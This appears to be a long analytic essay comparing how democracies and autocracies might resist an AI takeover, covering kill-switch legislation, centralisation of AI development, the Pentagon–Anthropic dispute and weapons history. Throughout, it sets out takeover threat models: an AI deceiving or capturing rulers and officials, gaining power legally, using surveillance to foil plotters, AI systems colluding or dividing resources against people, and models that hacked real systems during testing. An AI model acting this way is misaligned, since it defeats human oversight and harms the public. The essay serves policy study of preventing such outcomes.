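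Congress and the state attorneys general reacted only after the attack was over. They could help prevent the next one, but the Kill Switch Act as introduced appears not to cover incidents like this one, because it excludes both structured tests and systems that a company does not offer to others. Under the Act, companies would have 15 days to report an incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists the reportable events, which include ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down.

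The executive branch can move faster. The Commerce Department acted within days when it restricted Anthropic's models in June, although Lieu complained that it had to use an export law "awkwardly". His bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. In a fast emergency, a democracy would then depend on a few officials whom an AI could try to deceive. Even if the AI succeeded, the company could still shut it down.

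Courts can stop a government from abusing its power to shut down AI models. In 2026 a federal judge found that a US action against an AI company was probably illegal retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* But a company could also delay a justified shutdown by going to court.

### When an AI needs many people's consent

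Divided power is most effective at stopping an AI when the AI needs several institutions to cooperate. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of winning over a single ruler, and the same chance with each of six independent bodies. If it needs all six bodies, its chance of success is 0.3^6, or less than 0.1 percent. If it needs only one, its chance is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 percent.

Taking command of an army generally requires many people to cooperate. The US president might sign the order, but Congress would have to keep funding the army, judges would have to allow the order, and thousands of officers would have to obey it. Each of them would have time to see what was happening and refuse. Renting computers or opening a bank account usually requires only one willing provider, so an AI can keep asking until somebody agrees. An autocracy with many private companies has that weakness too.

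The first calculation also assumes that the six bodies stay independent. Harari told Gardels that elections alone cannot correct a government that controls the courts and the media, and that dictators often keep elections as a façade. An AI advising an elected leader could encourage him to weaken these institutions over several years, before the AI did anything they would have tried to stop.

Polarisation is another danger, because an AI would need only enough supporters to prevent a majority from acting against it. Harari told Spotmedia that democracy is a conversation and collapses if most of the voices belong to bots, so he wants governments to ban AI systems from posing as people. So far, though, AI has divided Americans less than many other issues. Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, calls fear or dislike of AI a rare issue that unites voters of both parties.

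Politicians who agree about the danger can still disagree about who should deal with it. The original version of a second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to one sponsor's later summary, the bill would keep state laws more protective than the federal ones.

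### Overseers that use the same AI

Barak, who works on AI at Harvard and OpenAI, warns that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, and may be unable to restrain a government that acts at AI speed. He wants overseers, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems of their own. An AI monitor could read more documents than any human inspector, and a government might let it see more secrets because its memory could be erased afterwards.

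Using AI could make oversight much faster, but it would also make the overseers depend on AI companies. If one company's model drafted a ministry's plan, the court's summary of the case and a newspaper's analysis, a flaw in that model could mislead all three.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows another danger of relying on too few models. The company first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and, within hours, finished work that would usually take days. If every available model had had the same filters, the investigation would have been slower.

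### Gaining power within the law

An AI might also gain power without breaking any law. In Argentina, a democracy, President Javier Milei's government has proposed a new kind of company, the "non-human corporation". It could own property, hire workers, sign contracts and sue, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. The OECD's *Harari Warns of Risks in Milei's Proposal to Grant Legal Personhood* (2026) reports Harari's warning that the plan could leave nobody accountable for what autonomous agents do in the economy and in politics.

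An AI that gains power legally is a difficult case for his own argument about democracies. Courts protect property and enforce contracts, so the institutions that would resist an illegal seizure of power would defend the gains of a company that obeyed the law. An AI-run company might legally buy data centres, advise ministries and pay for political campaigns. A judge who suspected its motives would still need legal grounds to freeze its accounts. An autocrat could confiscate the company's assets on suspicion alone, which would be an advantage if the suspicion was correct and the AI was not already advising him.

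The Argentine bill would still require each company to have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). The minister Federico Sturzenegger told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that in September the plan was still a bill, and that experts called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

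Unlimited liability gives the promoter a strong reason to watch the company, but not the ability to understand what its AI is doing. An AI could also work through an ordinary company whose human directors follow its advice, so refusing it legal personhood would block only one route. AI Frontiers says that American laws that stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons have little immediate effect, because AI systems already lack legal rights. It also cites the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful. One possible benefit is that an AI would have less reason to steal what it wants if it could earn it.

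### Security services, party leaders and rival factions

Autocracies have fewer centres of power than democracies, but they usually have more than one. Harari uses Roman emperors to show how easily an AI could control a ruler, but their history also shows that the people around a ruler can remove him. In October 1964, Soviet party leaders forced Nikita Khrushchev from office within days. A general or party leader might notice that the orders an AI gave through a dictator made no sense, and act against them.

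Such people could act quickly, because a security service that does not need a warrant could occupy a data centre within hours, whereas American police might have to convince a judge first. The result could be a new dictator, but a human would hold power rather than an AI.

Before plotters can act against a dictator controlled by an AI, they have to find one another, which is difficult. An opposition party in a democracy can meet openly and accuse the president of taking orders from an AI. A general who says this about a dictator risks his life, and he does not know which colleagues would report him. He also may not know whether a strange order came from the AI or from the ruler himself.

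AI surveillance would make plotting harder still. Harari notes that Romania's Communist-era secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers but could not watch everyone all the time. AI systems could come much closer to doing so. If the AI that controlled the ruler also ran his surveillance, it could detect a plot before the plotters were ready. A ruler who kept AI out of his intelligence service would preserve this check on the AI, but he would also be easier to plot against.

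Factions might also compete for the AI's help. A minister who used it to defeat his rivals would give it more authority and leave fewer people able to resist it. Politicians in a democracy could make the same mistake, but they have less reason to take the risk because losing an election is usually less dangerous than losing a power struggle in a dictatorship.

### Whether rival AI systems would restrain one another

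Other AI systems might be fast enough to stop a takeover even if human institutions are too slow. Systems from different makers could have different goals, so each would lose if another took over and would have a reason to expose the attempt. People too weak to defeat either of two powerful systems might still be able to decide which one won.

Barak offers a reason to think AI monitors can already work. He believes today's models show "bounded misalignment", meaning they may cut corners or misunderstand a task but generally don't pretend to do it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, a model doing a job and a model checking its work are unlikely to conspire. Barak accepts that more capable models might begin to scheme, and that extra monitors would be useless if they all colluded.

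There is already evidence that AI models share weaknesses. Goel and colleagues found that AI graders tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Sabin reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Models from three rival companies had therefore failed in a similar way. These shared weaknesses make the models less reliable as checks on one another, though they don't show that the models would help one another take over.

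AI systems with different goals might also prefer a bargain to a fight. Suppose two of them could fight for control of a country's resources, each with an even chance of winning, and the fight would destroy a fifth of those resources. Each could expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, which is half of the remaining 80 percent. Dividing the resources peacefully would give each system 50 percent and leave people with nothing.

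People could prevent that deal only if their help raised one system's chance of winning by enough. If it raised that chance to 80 percent, their alliance could expect 64 percent of the resources, so people could offer the system slightly more than 50 percent and keep almost 14 percent. With only a 60 percent chance of winning, the alliance could expect just 48 percent, and the system would do better by dealing with its rival. Rivalry between AI systems therefore protects people best while they still control things the systems need, such as power stations and chip factories.

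A bargain between AI systems also requires trust. Two systems might be able to inspect each other's code, which human negotiators cannot do with each other's minds, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights. If the systems could not verify each other's promises either, they might keep competing, which would give people more time to act.

### What COVID-19 suggests about speed

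COVID-19 offers some evidence about how different governments handle a fast emergency. In early January 2020, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues about a new illness. The authorities were slow to heed such warnings, but on 23 January they closed off the city of about 11 million people, faster than most democracies could have. China then kept its "zero-COVID" policy until December 2022, long after most other countries had eased their restrictions, which fits Harari's view that centralised systems correct their mistakes slowly.

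Democracies varied widely in how quickly they responded to Covid-19. New Zealand began a national lockdown less than a month after its first confirmed case, while Britain took almost two months. A few examples cannot show which type of government did better overall, and comparisons are hard because secretive governments may not report deaths honestly.

The lesson about bad news probably applies to AI, since a local official has as much reason to hide a dangerous AI failure as a dangerous disease. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Unlike a virus, an AI could read a government's plans or imitate a minister's voice. Lockdowns needed millions of people to cooperate for months, whereas a few operators could shut down a data centre. Governments had weeks to respond to COVID-19, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a weekend.

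Barak adds that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have been slow to act on climate change, and that AI risk might be more like climate change in being gradual, spread out and politically contested. In that case an autocrat's ability to give fast orders would help little, because nobody would see a reason to give them.

Democracies can prepare for a fast crisis by agreeing on emergency powers beforehand. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that comprehensive response protocols could reduce the harm. A think-tank report described by TIME says that Britain has not yet done enough, and that officials need powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models. A group of British MPs has proposed letting the government shut down data centres in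 an AI emergency, according to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems*.

An early response matters because the later options are bad. *How to kill a rogue AI* describes three that RAND considered for an AI that had already spread widely: building another AI to hunt it down, shutting off parts of the global internet, or using a nuclear explosion to create an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics. RAND thought each might fail. Some autocracies have already shut off their own internet during protests, but this would not remove an AI from computers abroad.

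### Takeovers that cross borders

A democracy's courts and newspapers could not protect it from an AI that had taken over a foreign state. That AI would control an army, an intelligence service and possibly nuclear weapons. The state's sovereignty could also protect the AI, since bombing its data centres would be an act of war. If the AI kept the dictator in place as a figurehead, foreign governments might go on negotiating with him for months without realising he was no longer in charge.

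The more powerful the captured state, the further the danger would spread. An AI that took over a small, poor autocracy would have few weapons and little computing power. One that took over the United States could reach almost everywhere, because governments and companies around the world use American models and cloud services. When Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide in June 2026, a decision made in Washington quickly affected users abroad. Barak also expects that a catastrophe for the United States would have effects worldwide.

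Good institutions at home protect a society less if takeovers can spread between countries. In the invented example at the start of this comparison, an open society had a 1 percent risk of takeover and an autocracy 2 percent. If these risks are independent and a takeover in either country has a 50 percent chance of spreading to the other, the open society's risk rises to about 2 percent and the autocracy's to about 2.5 percent. If a takeover always spreads, both face a risk of about 3 percent, although it is still more likely to begin in the autocracy.

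Foreign governments that the AI did not yet control would be further centres of power, and they could help to stop a takeover by cutting off the AI's trade, money and network connections. But they would first have to agree that a takeover had happened, and some might suspect that the accusation was an excuse for war. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* argues that governments already have the legal tools to respond but lack a plan for who declares an international emergency and who keeps communication open between them.

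## Whether democracies centralise AI development under security pressure

Congress, the courts and rival companies can resist an AI only if they still have some power over it when it becomes dangerous. A government that fears a foreign rival might take that power away. It could merge the country's AI developers into a single project, hide the project from foreign spies, and put it under an official who answers only to the president. A misaligned AI inside the project would have few people to win over, and no domestic competitor would have the expertise or the motive to expose it. The democracy would then have the single point of failure that Harari attributes to dictatorships.

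This convergence argument holds only if security pressure pushes democracies to centralise AI development and a democracy's central project is about as easy to capture as a dictator. The second condition is doubtful while voters can replace the president and Congress can cut off the project's money.

Democracies give individuals some very dangerous powers. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. She sees responsibility similarly concentrated in the chief executives who decide whether to release frontier models. If five companies merged, one person would make that decision instead of five, and there would be no rival chief executive to criticise it.

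### From government contracts to a national project

A government can become much more involved in AI without reducing the number of developers. The possible steps run roughly from mild to drastic:

1. **Buying:** The government uses a company's models and sets conditions in the contract.
2. **Regulating:** It requires security measures or audits, and may block a release.
3. **Compelling:** It orders a company to supply a model or remove its limits.
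4. **Owning:** It takes shares in the companies or buys them outright.
5. **Merging:** It combines their researchers, computers and models in one project.

Government ownership of AI companies is different from merging their work. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and shareholdings or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. A government could own half of each of five companies and let them keep competing, or it could merge their work by contract while leaving every company in private hands.

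Only merging reduces the number of separate developers. But if one office can order every company to change its models, a misaligned AI might only need to deceive that office, so compulsion can also create something close to a single point of failure.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

The best-known forecast of a central project is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could protect a superintelligent system from Chinese spies and the government would not leave anything so powerful in private hands. He thought the government might set up a joint venture with cloud companies and AI labs, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily, instead of nationalising them.

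Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, referring to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

In January 2025 President Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House initially believed that leaving commercial AI alone was the best way to beat China. Rivalry with China can therefore be a reason for a government to stay out of AI development as well as to centralise it.

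Public ownership attracted more interest in 2026, partly for reasons unrelated to China. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. R Street also cites reports that senior officials had held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or a share of profits. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that oligarchs should not control it. R Street objects that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, which would weaken competition and innovation.

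A government that owned half of every AI company would have good reason to stop them racing each other, because it would share the losses from a disaster that began at any of them. It could also more easily impose the same mistake on all of them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The sharpest conflict between the US government and an AI company in 2026 was over how the armed forces could use a model, rather than who should build it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company that a new deployment would require it to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.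 It said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions on use.

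After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

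The Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out. Instead it labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and in its appeal brief Anthropic (2026) explains that this led to cases in two courts:

- **San Francisco:** Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation provisionally on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was still free to choose its suppliers.
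- **Washington:** An appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of a military operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

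The dispute offers some support to both sides of the argument about pluralism. Anthropic refused a demand from its own government, stayed in business and won in one of two courts. But Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns, and this competition made it easy for the Pentagon to replace Anthropic. Anthropic's restrictions were also only promises in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with Claude.

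The Pentagon also has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can hold the government, but not a supplier, responsible for the country's defence. Still, if suppliers may not set limits, one fewer group can object when a military gives an AI too much authority.

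### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The same day, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

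The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

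Gan notes that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's race model, the audits could reduce the danger if they led to better safety work, but the companies would race as fast as before.

Security officials are closely involved. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that justified the company's designation. Another company facing a similar dispute might hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request from the same people.

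### Centralisation or closer ties

| Event | What it changed | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause, January 2026 | The Pentagon no longer accepts suppliers' own limits | Buying |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, February | Nothing, because the Pentagon did not carry it out | Compelling |
| OpenAI's classified deal, February | Another company's models on secret networks | Buying |
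| Supply-chain labels, February and March | Defence work closed to Anthropic | Buying, used as a punishment |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June | The government stopped a release | Regulating |
| Reported talks about federal stakes, by June | No announced purchase | Owning, if it happens |
| White House Accord, September | Shared commitments on safety controls and audits, with deadlines added in December | Voluntary regulation |

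None of these events merged two developers, and most show only closer ties. The strongest sign of centralisation is the executive's attempt to decide alone how the military may use every supplier's models. That affects the second stage of a takeover, when a system gains authority, but does not change how many organisations could build a dangerous system.

The Accord could make the companies more alike without merging them. If they adopt the same controls and hire the same auditor, their safeguards would be more likely to fail together.

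Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true, particularly if a crisis changes what politicians will accept. By December 2026, security pressure had brought the government into disputes over contracts and releases, but the leading American companies were still separate and competing.

### One Western project or several

Forethought gives the fullest analysis of what a merger would change. One Western project would face no Western rivals, although its own teams might still race each other. Its effect on the race with China is much less clear. A country with a long lead can afford to stop and make its systems safer, and pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead. But there are several ways this could go wrong:

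- China might merge its own projects in response, and so keep up.
- A large official project might be more bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas.
- China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- If politicians had justified the project as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

A single merged project would have fewer security systems to defend against theft, but some weaknesses depend on the total number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could still have many. China would also have a stronger motive to steal from it. Forethought therefore thinks that merging would do more to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which is one of the best equipped to steal them.

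Forethought worries most about how centralisation would affect power. A single project would control more resources than any of its predecessors and would have no commercial need to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the government, since the president's attention is limited. A well-designed project could license its models to many companies and accept outside checks, but its leaders could reverse that policy, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell access to survive.

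Forethought also rejects the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can split the market and still cover its costs. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, a government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. (That would spread copies more widely, with some of the risks of open weights.)

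Its tentative conclusion in December 2024 that centralising would do more harm than good assumes that governments could feasibly regulate racing between Western companies. That assumption looks weaker two years later, because the Accord relies on voluntary pledges and does not limit the speed of development. The concern about power now looks more serious, because Lin found that the executive had punished an AI company for its criticism while the government still had other suppliers. A government that controlled the only project might be even less tolerant of critics inside the project.

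### The best case for centralising

The case for a single project is strongest for someone who thinks misaligned AI is much more dangerous than Forethought does. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 percent and accepts that a higher chance of AI takeover might outweigh its concerns about power.

Suppose that merging all the developers would cut the risk of AI takeover by a quarter but double the risk of a permanent human dictatorship from 5 to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and the example treats the two outcomes as alternatives:

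| | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover risk starts at 8% | 8% + 5% = 13% | 6% + 10% = 16% |
| AI takeover risk starts at 40% | 40% + 5% = 45% | 30% + 10% = 40% |

Merging increases the total risk in the first case and reduces it in the second, even though it changes each danger by the same proportion in both.

A supporter would expect a single project to reduce takeover risk. It could pause development for months without losing customers to a domestic rival, and in race models a lone developer is generally more cautious than two. The state could give it stronger security than companies can achieve alone. Its staff could study a worrying result together instead of keeping it from competitors. A treaty with China would also be easier to negotiate and verify if each side had only one project to inspect.

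These advantages of centralising depend on the project being willing to stop, but governments are most likely to create such a project when they fear losing a race. Some of the advantages are also available without merging developers. Forethought suggests that several developers could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. It also describes a limited project that would only train and safety-test the most powerful models, then share access to slightly less advanced ones with private companies. Either arrangement would address the problem of the most optimistic developer deciding for everyone, while still letting other organisations examine and criticise the results.

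### When a democracy changes during the dangerous period

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Comparisons between democracies and autocracies usually assume that each country's system of government stays the same. The three researchers consider the danger significantly higher if a country has only one frontier project, because no other organisation would have similar capabilities or the skill to find a hidden loyalty in the project's models.

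The people leading such a coup might unknowingly rely on a misaligned AI that only pretended to serve them. Davidson and colleagues think the coup might succeed temporarily, until the AI took power for itself.

The invented example at the start of this comparison shows why a change of regime matters. In it, the total takeover risk was 1 percent for the open society and 2 percent for the autocracy. If the open society became an autocracy after its developers had produced a dangerous system, it would combine its own high first-stage risk with an autocracy's weak resistance:

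0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8 percent

If the chance of that change were 20 percent, the open society's overall risk would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8, or 2.4 percent, which is higher than the autocracy's. The two risks would be equal at a chance of about 14 percent. The safety of a democracy with many developers therefore depends heavily on it staying a democracy while it develops dangerous AI.

### China's competing companies

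As far as outsiders can tell, China has not built a centralised AI project like the one some Americans want in order to beat it. In 2017 the government chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms in separate fields. DeepSeek, which later became one of the country's most prominent developers, was not part of that plan and grew out of a hedge fund in 2023. It competes with Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and others for customers, researchers and scarce chips.

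The Communist Party has many ways to direct these companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and state-linked funds hold small stakes with special rights in parts of Alibaba and ByteDance. Regulators can also act suddenly. In November 2020 they halted the stock market launch of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them. Ant restructured its business under their supervision and, unlike Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, did not fight them in court.

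China has several AI developers under a single political authority. Its companies can race one another and cut corners, so it shares some of the weaknesses that sceptics see in open societies. A misaligned AI that won over the party's leadership could also use the party's control over every company. It would still have to deal with technical staff at several firms, which gives China some protection that a single national laboratory would lack, but those firms could do little to resist an order that appeared to come from the leadership.

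The United States has several developers too, but its president does not have the same power over them. The Anthropic dispute shows that an administration can push a company hard, but that a judge can block some of its actions. If the United States merged its AI companies and China responded by doing the same, both would lose some of the protection of having separate developers.

### Which checks would survive inside a central project

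Courts would probably lose the most power. Anthropic could sue because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. An engineer who objected to an order inside a secret project would not have those resources, and the evidence might be classified. Judges are also reluctant to intervene in defence matters. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to pause Anthropic's supply-risk label because it did not want "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a military conflict, according to MeriTalk. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

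Congress would still control funding and could require regular reports, but secrecy would limit how many members understood what they were funding, as it did with the Manhattan Project. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which a defence research agency builds a superintelligence and its director decides to seize power. Congress could order the agency to hand the system over, but the director could refuse, and the system could defeat an army sent by the president. One reader replies that agency staff might defect, sabotage the plan or alert the public, and that a data centre still needs its host country's electricity. Both could be right at different levels of capability. Congress could shut down a project whose AI still depended on people for power and repairs, but it would have to act before that changed.

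Centralisation might help auditors, since a state could give them all of a project's records. But they would have no second developer for comparison, and they might not be able to publish their doubts. Whether they reported only to the president or also to Congress would matter a great deal. Davidson and colleagues want the executive and the legislature each to have their own AI experts. They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

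Elections would continue, and a new president could replace the project's director. But in Gan's main scenario, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months when three labs race, so it could begin and end between two presidential elections. If a common rule bound every lab, the period would last 69 months and include at least one presidential election.

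## Restraint with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in democracies and autocracies

Governments have run large secret projects to build dangerous technology before, and how they handled nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is some guide to how they might treat AI. If democracies were more careful with these weapons than autocracies, they might also be less likely to build or release a dangerous AI system, even under pressure from a rival. The history of biological weapons offers some evidence that democracies were more careful, but the history of nuclear weapons offers very little.

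### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States and the Soviet Union are the most closely matched pair. Both were superpowers with nuclear arsenals and biological weapons programmes, and both signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The United States had already given up its biological weapons by then, while the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing.

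*Biological warfare*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the American biological weapons programme as having finally come to fruition, after 25 years of effort, when it ended. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the use of lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but continued its defensive research.

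Nixon renounced biological weapons mainly because he thought the United States could do without them. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and he told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A worldwide ban would also protect the country's advantage over poorer ones. Biological weapons are cheap, and if they became common, poorer countries could threaten the United States with something almost as deadly as a nuclear bomb.

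Domestic openness helped bring chemical and biological weapons policy to Nixon's attention. In March 1968, about 6,000 sheep died near an Army test range in Utah after a nerve gas test. Journalists investigated, members of Congress demanded answers, and critics of the Vietnam War were already attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides there. The National Security Council ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons policy on 28 May 1969, according to the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, circulated papers arguing for restraint, and the Congressional Record reprinted one on toxins. The critics were useful to Nixon because he was inclined to overrule the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep an offensive capability.

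But Congress did not vote on the decision. Nixon ended the programme with an order, as an autocrat could have done.

Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons, so the American argument that biological weapons were unnecessary applied equally to them. Yet within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, they set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines but secretly developed biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. They worked on smallpox, plague and antibiotic-resistant anthrax.

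The Soviet Union had several reasons for continuing. Leading biologists told the government that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and military money helped them rebuild a science that Stalin's government had badly damaged. The convention had no inspectors, so cheating carried little risk. Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. The former US diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American intelligence encouraged this doubt by feeding the Soviet military false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, the United States undid much of the benefit of publicly giving up its weapons.

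### What secrecy did to the two programmes

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Western governments suspected the truth but lacked proof of a large biological weapons programme until a senior scientist from its Biopreparat agency, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

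The CIA also broke the rules, keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. A Senate committee made this public in 1975, about five years after the order. Openness did not prevent the violation, but it may have kept it small, because a few officials can hide a small amount of toxin from Congress and the press much more easily than they could hide a network of factories for decades.

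The Manhattan Project weakens that argument, since it employed about 130,000 people at its peak and most Americans knew nothing about it until August 1945. But it stayed secret for only about three years, with the help of wartime censorship, whereas Biopreparat hid its purpose for some fifteen years in peacetime.

One pair of countries cannot prove that regime type made the difference, since the two also had different armies, economies and leaders. Still, the pair supports one of Harari's claims quite well, because the United States found and corrected its breach much sooner. It gives weaker support to the idea that democracies avoid building dangerous weapons, because the United States had spent a quarter of a century building these weapons.

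### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

*Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) gives the usual explanation that the United States built the first atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one. By the end of 1944, an American intelligence mission had found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project at Los Alamos as a result. He was the only scientist there known to have left for reasons of conscience.

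The Manhattan Project was meant to deter Hitler, but it continued at full speed after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, with the new purpose of ending the war with Japan. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July and dropped two on Japan in August, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. People still argue about whether the bombings were necessary. No other country has used nuclear weapons in war. The case matters for comparing regimes because a democracy did not pause the project when the original danger disappeared.

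The checks that contributed to Nixon's decision in 1969 hardly existed in 1945. Harry Truman was vice-president for months without knowing what the Manhattan Project was, and he received a full briefing only after nearly two weeks as president. In July, about 70 scientists signed a petition asking him not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the terms of surrender and refused them, but it never reached him.

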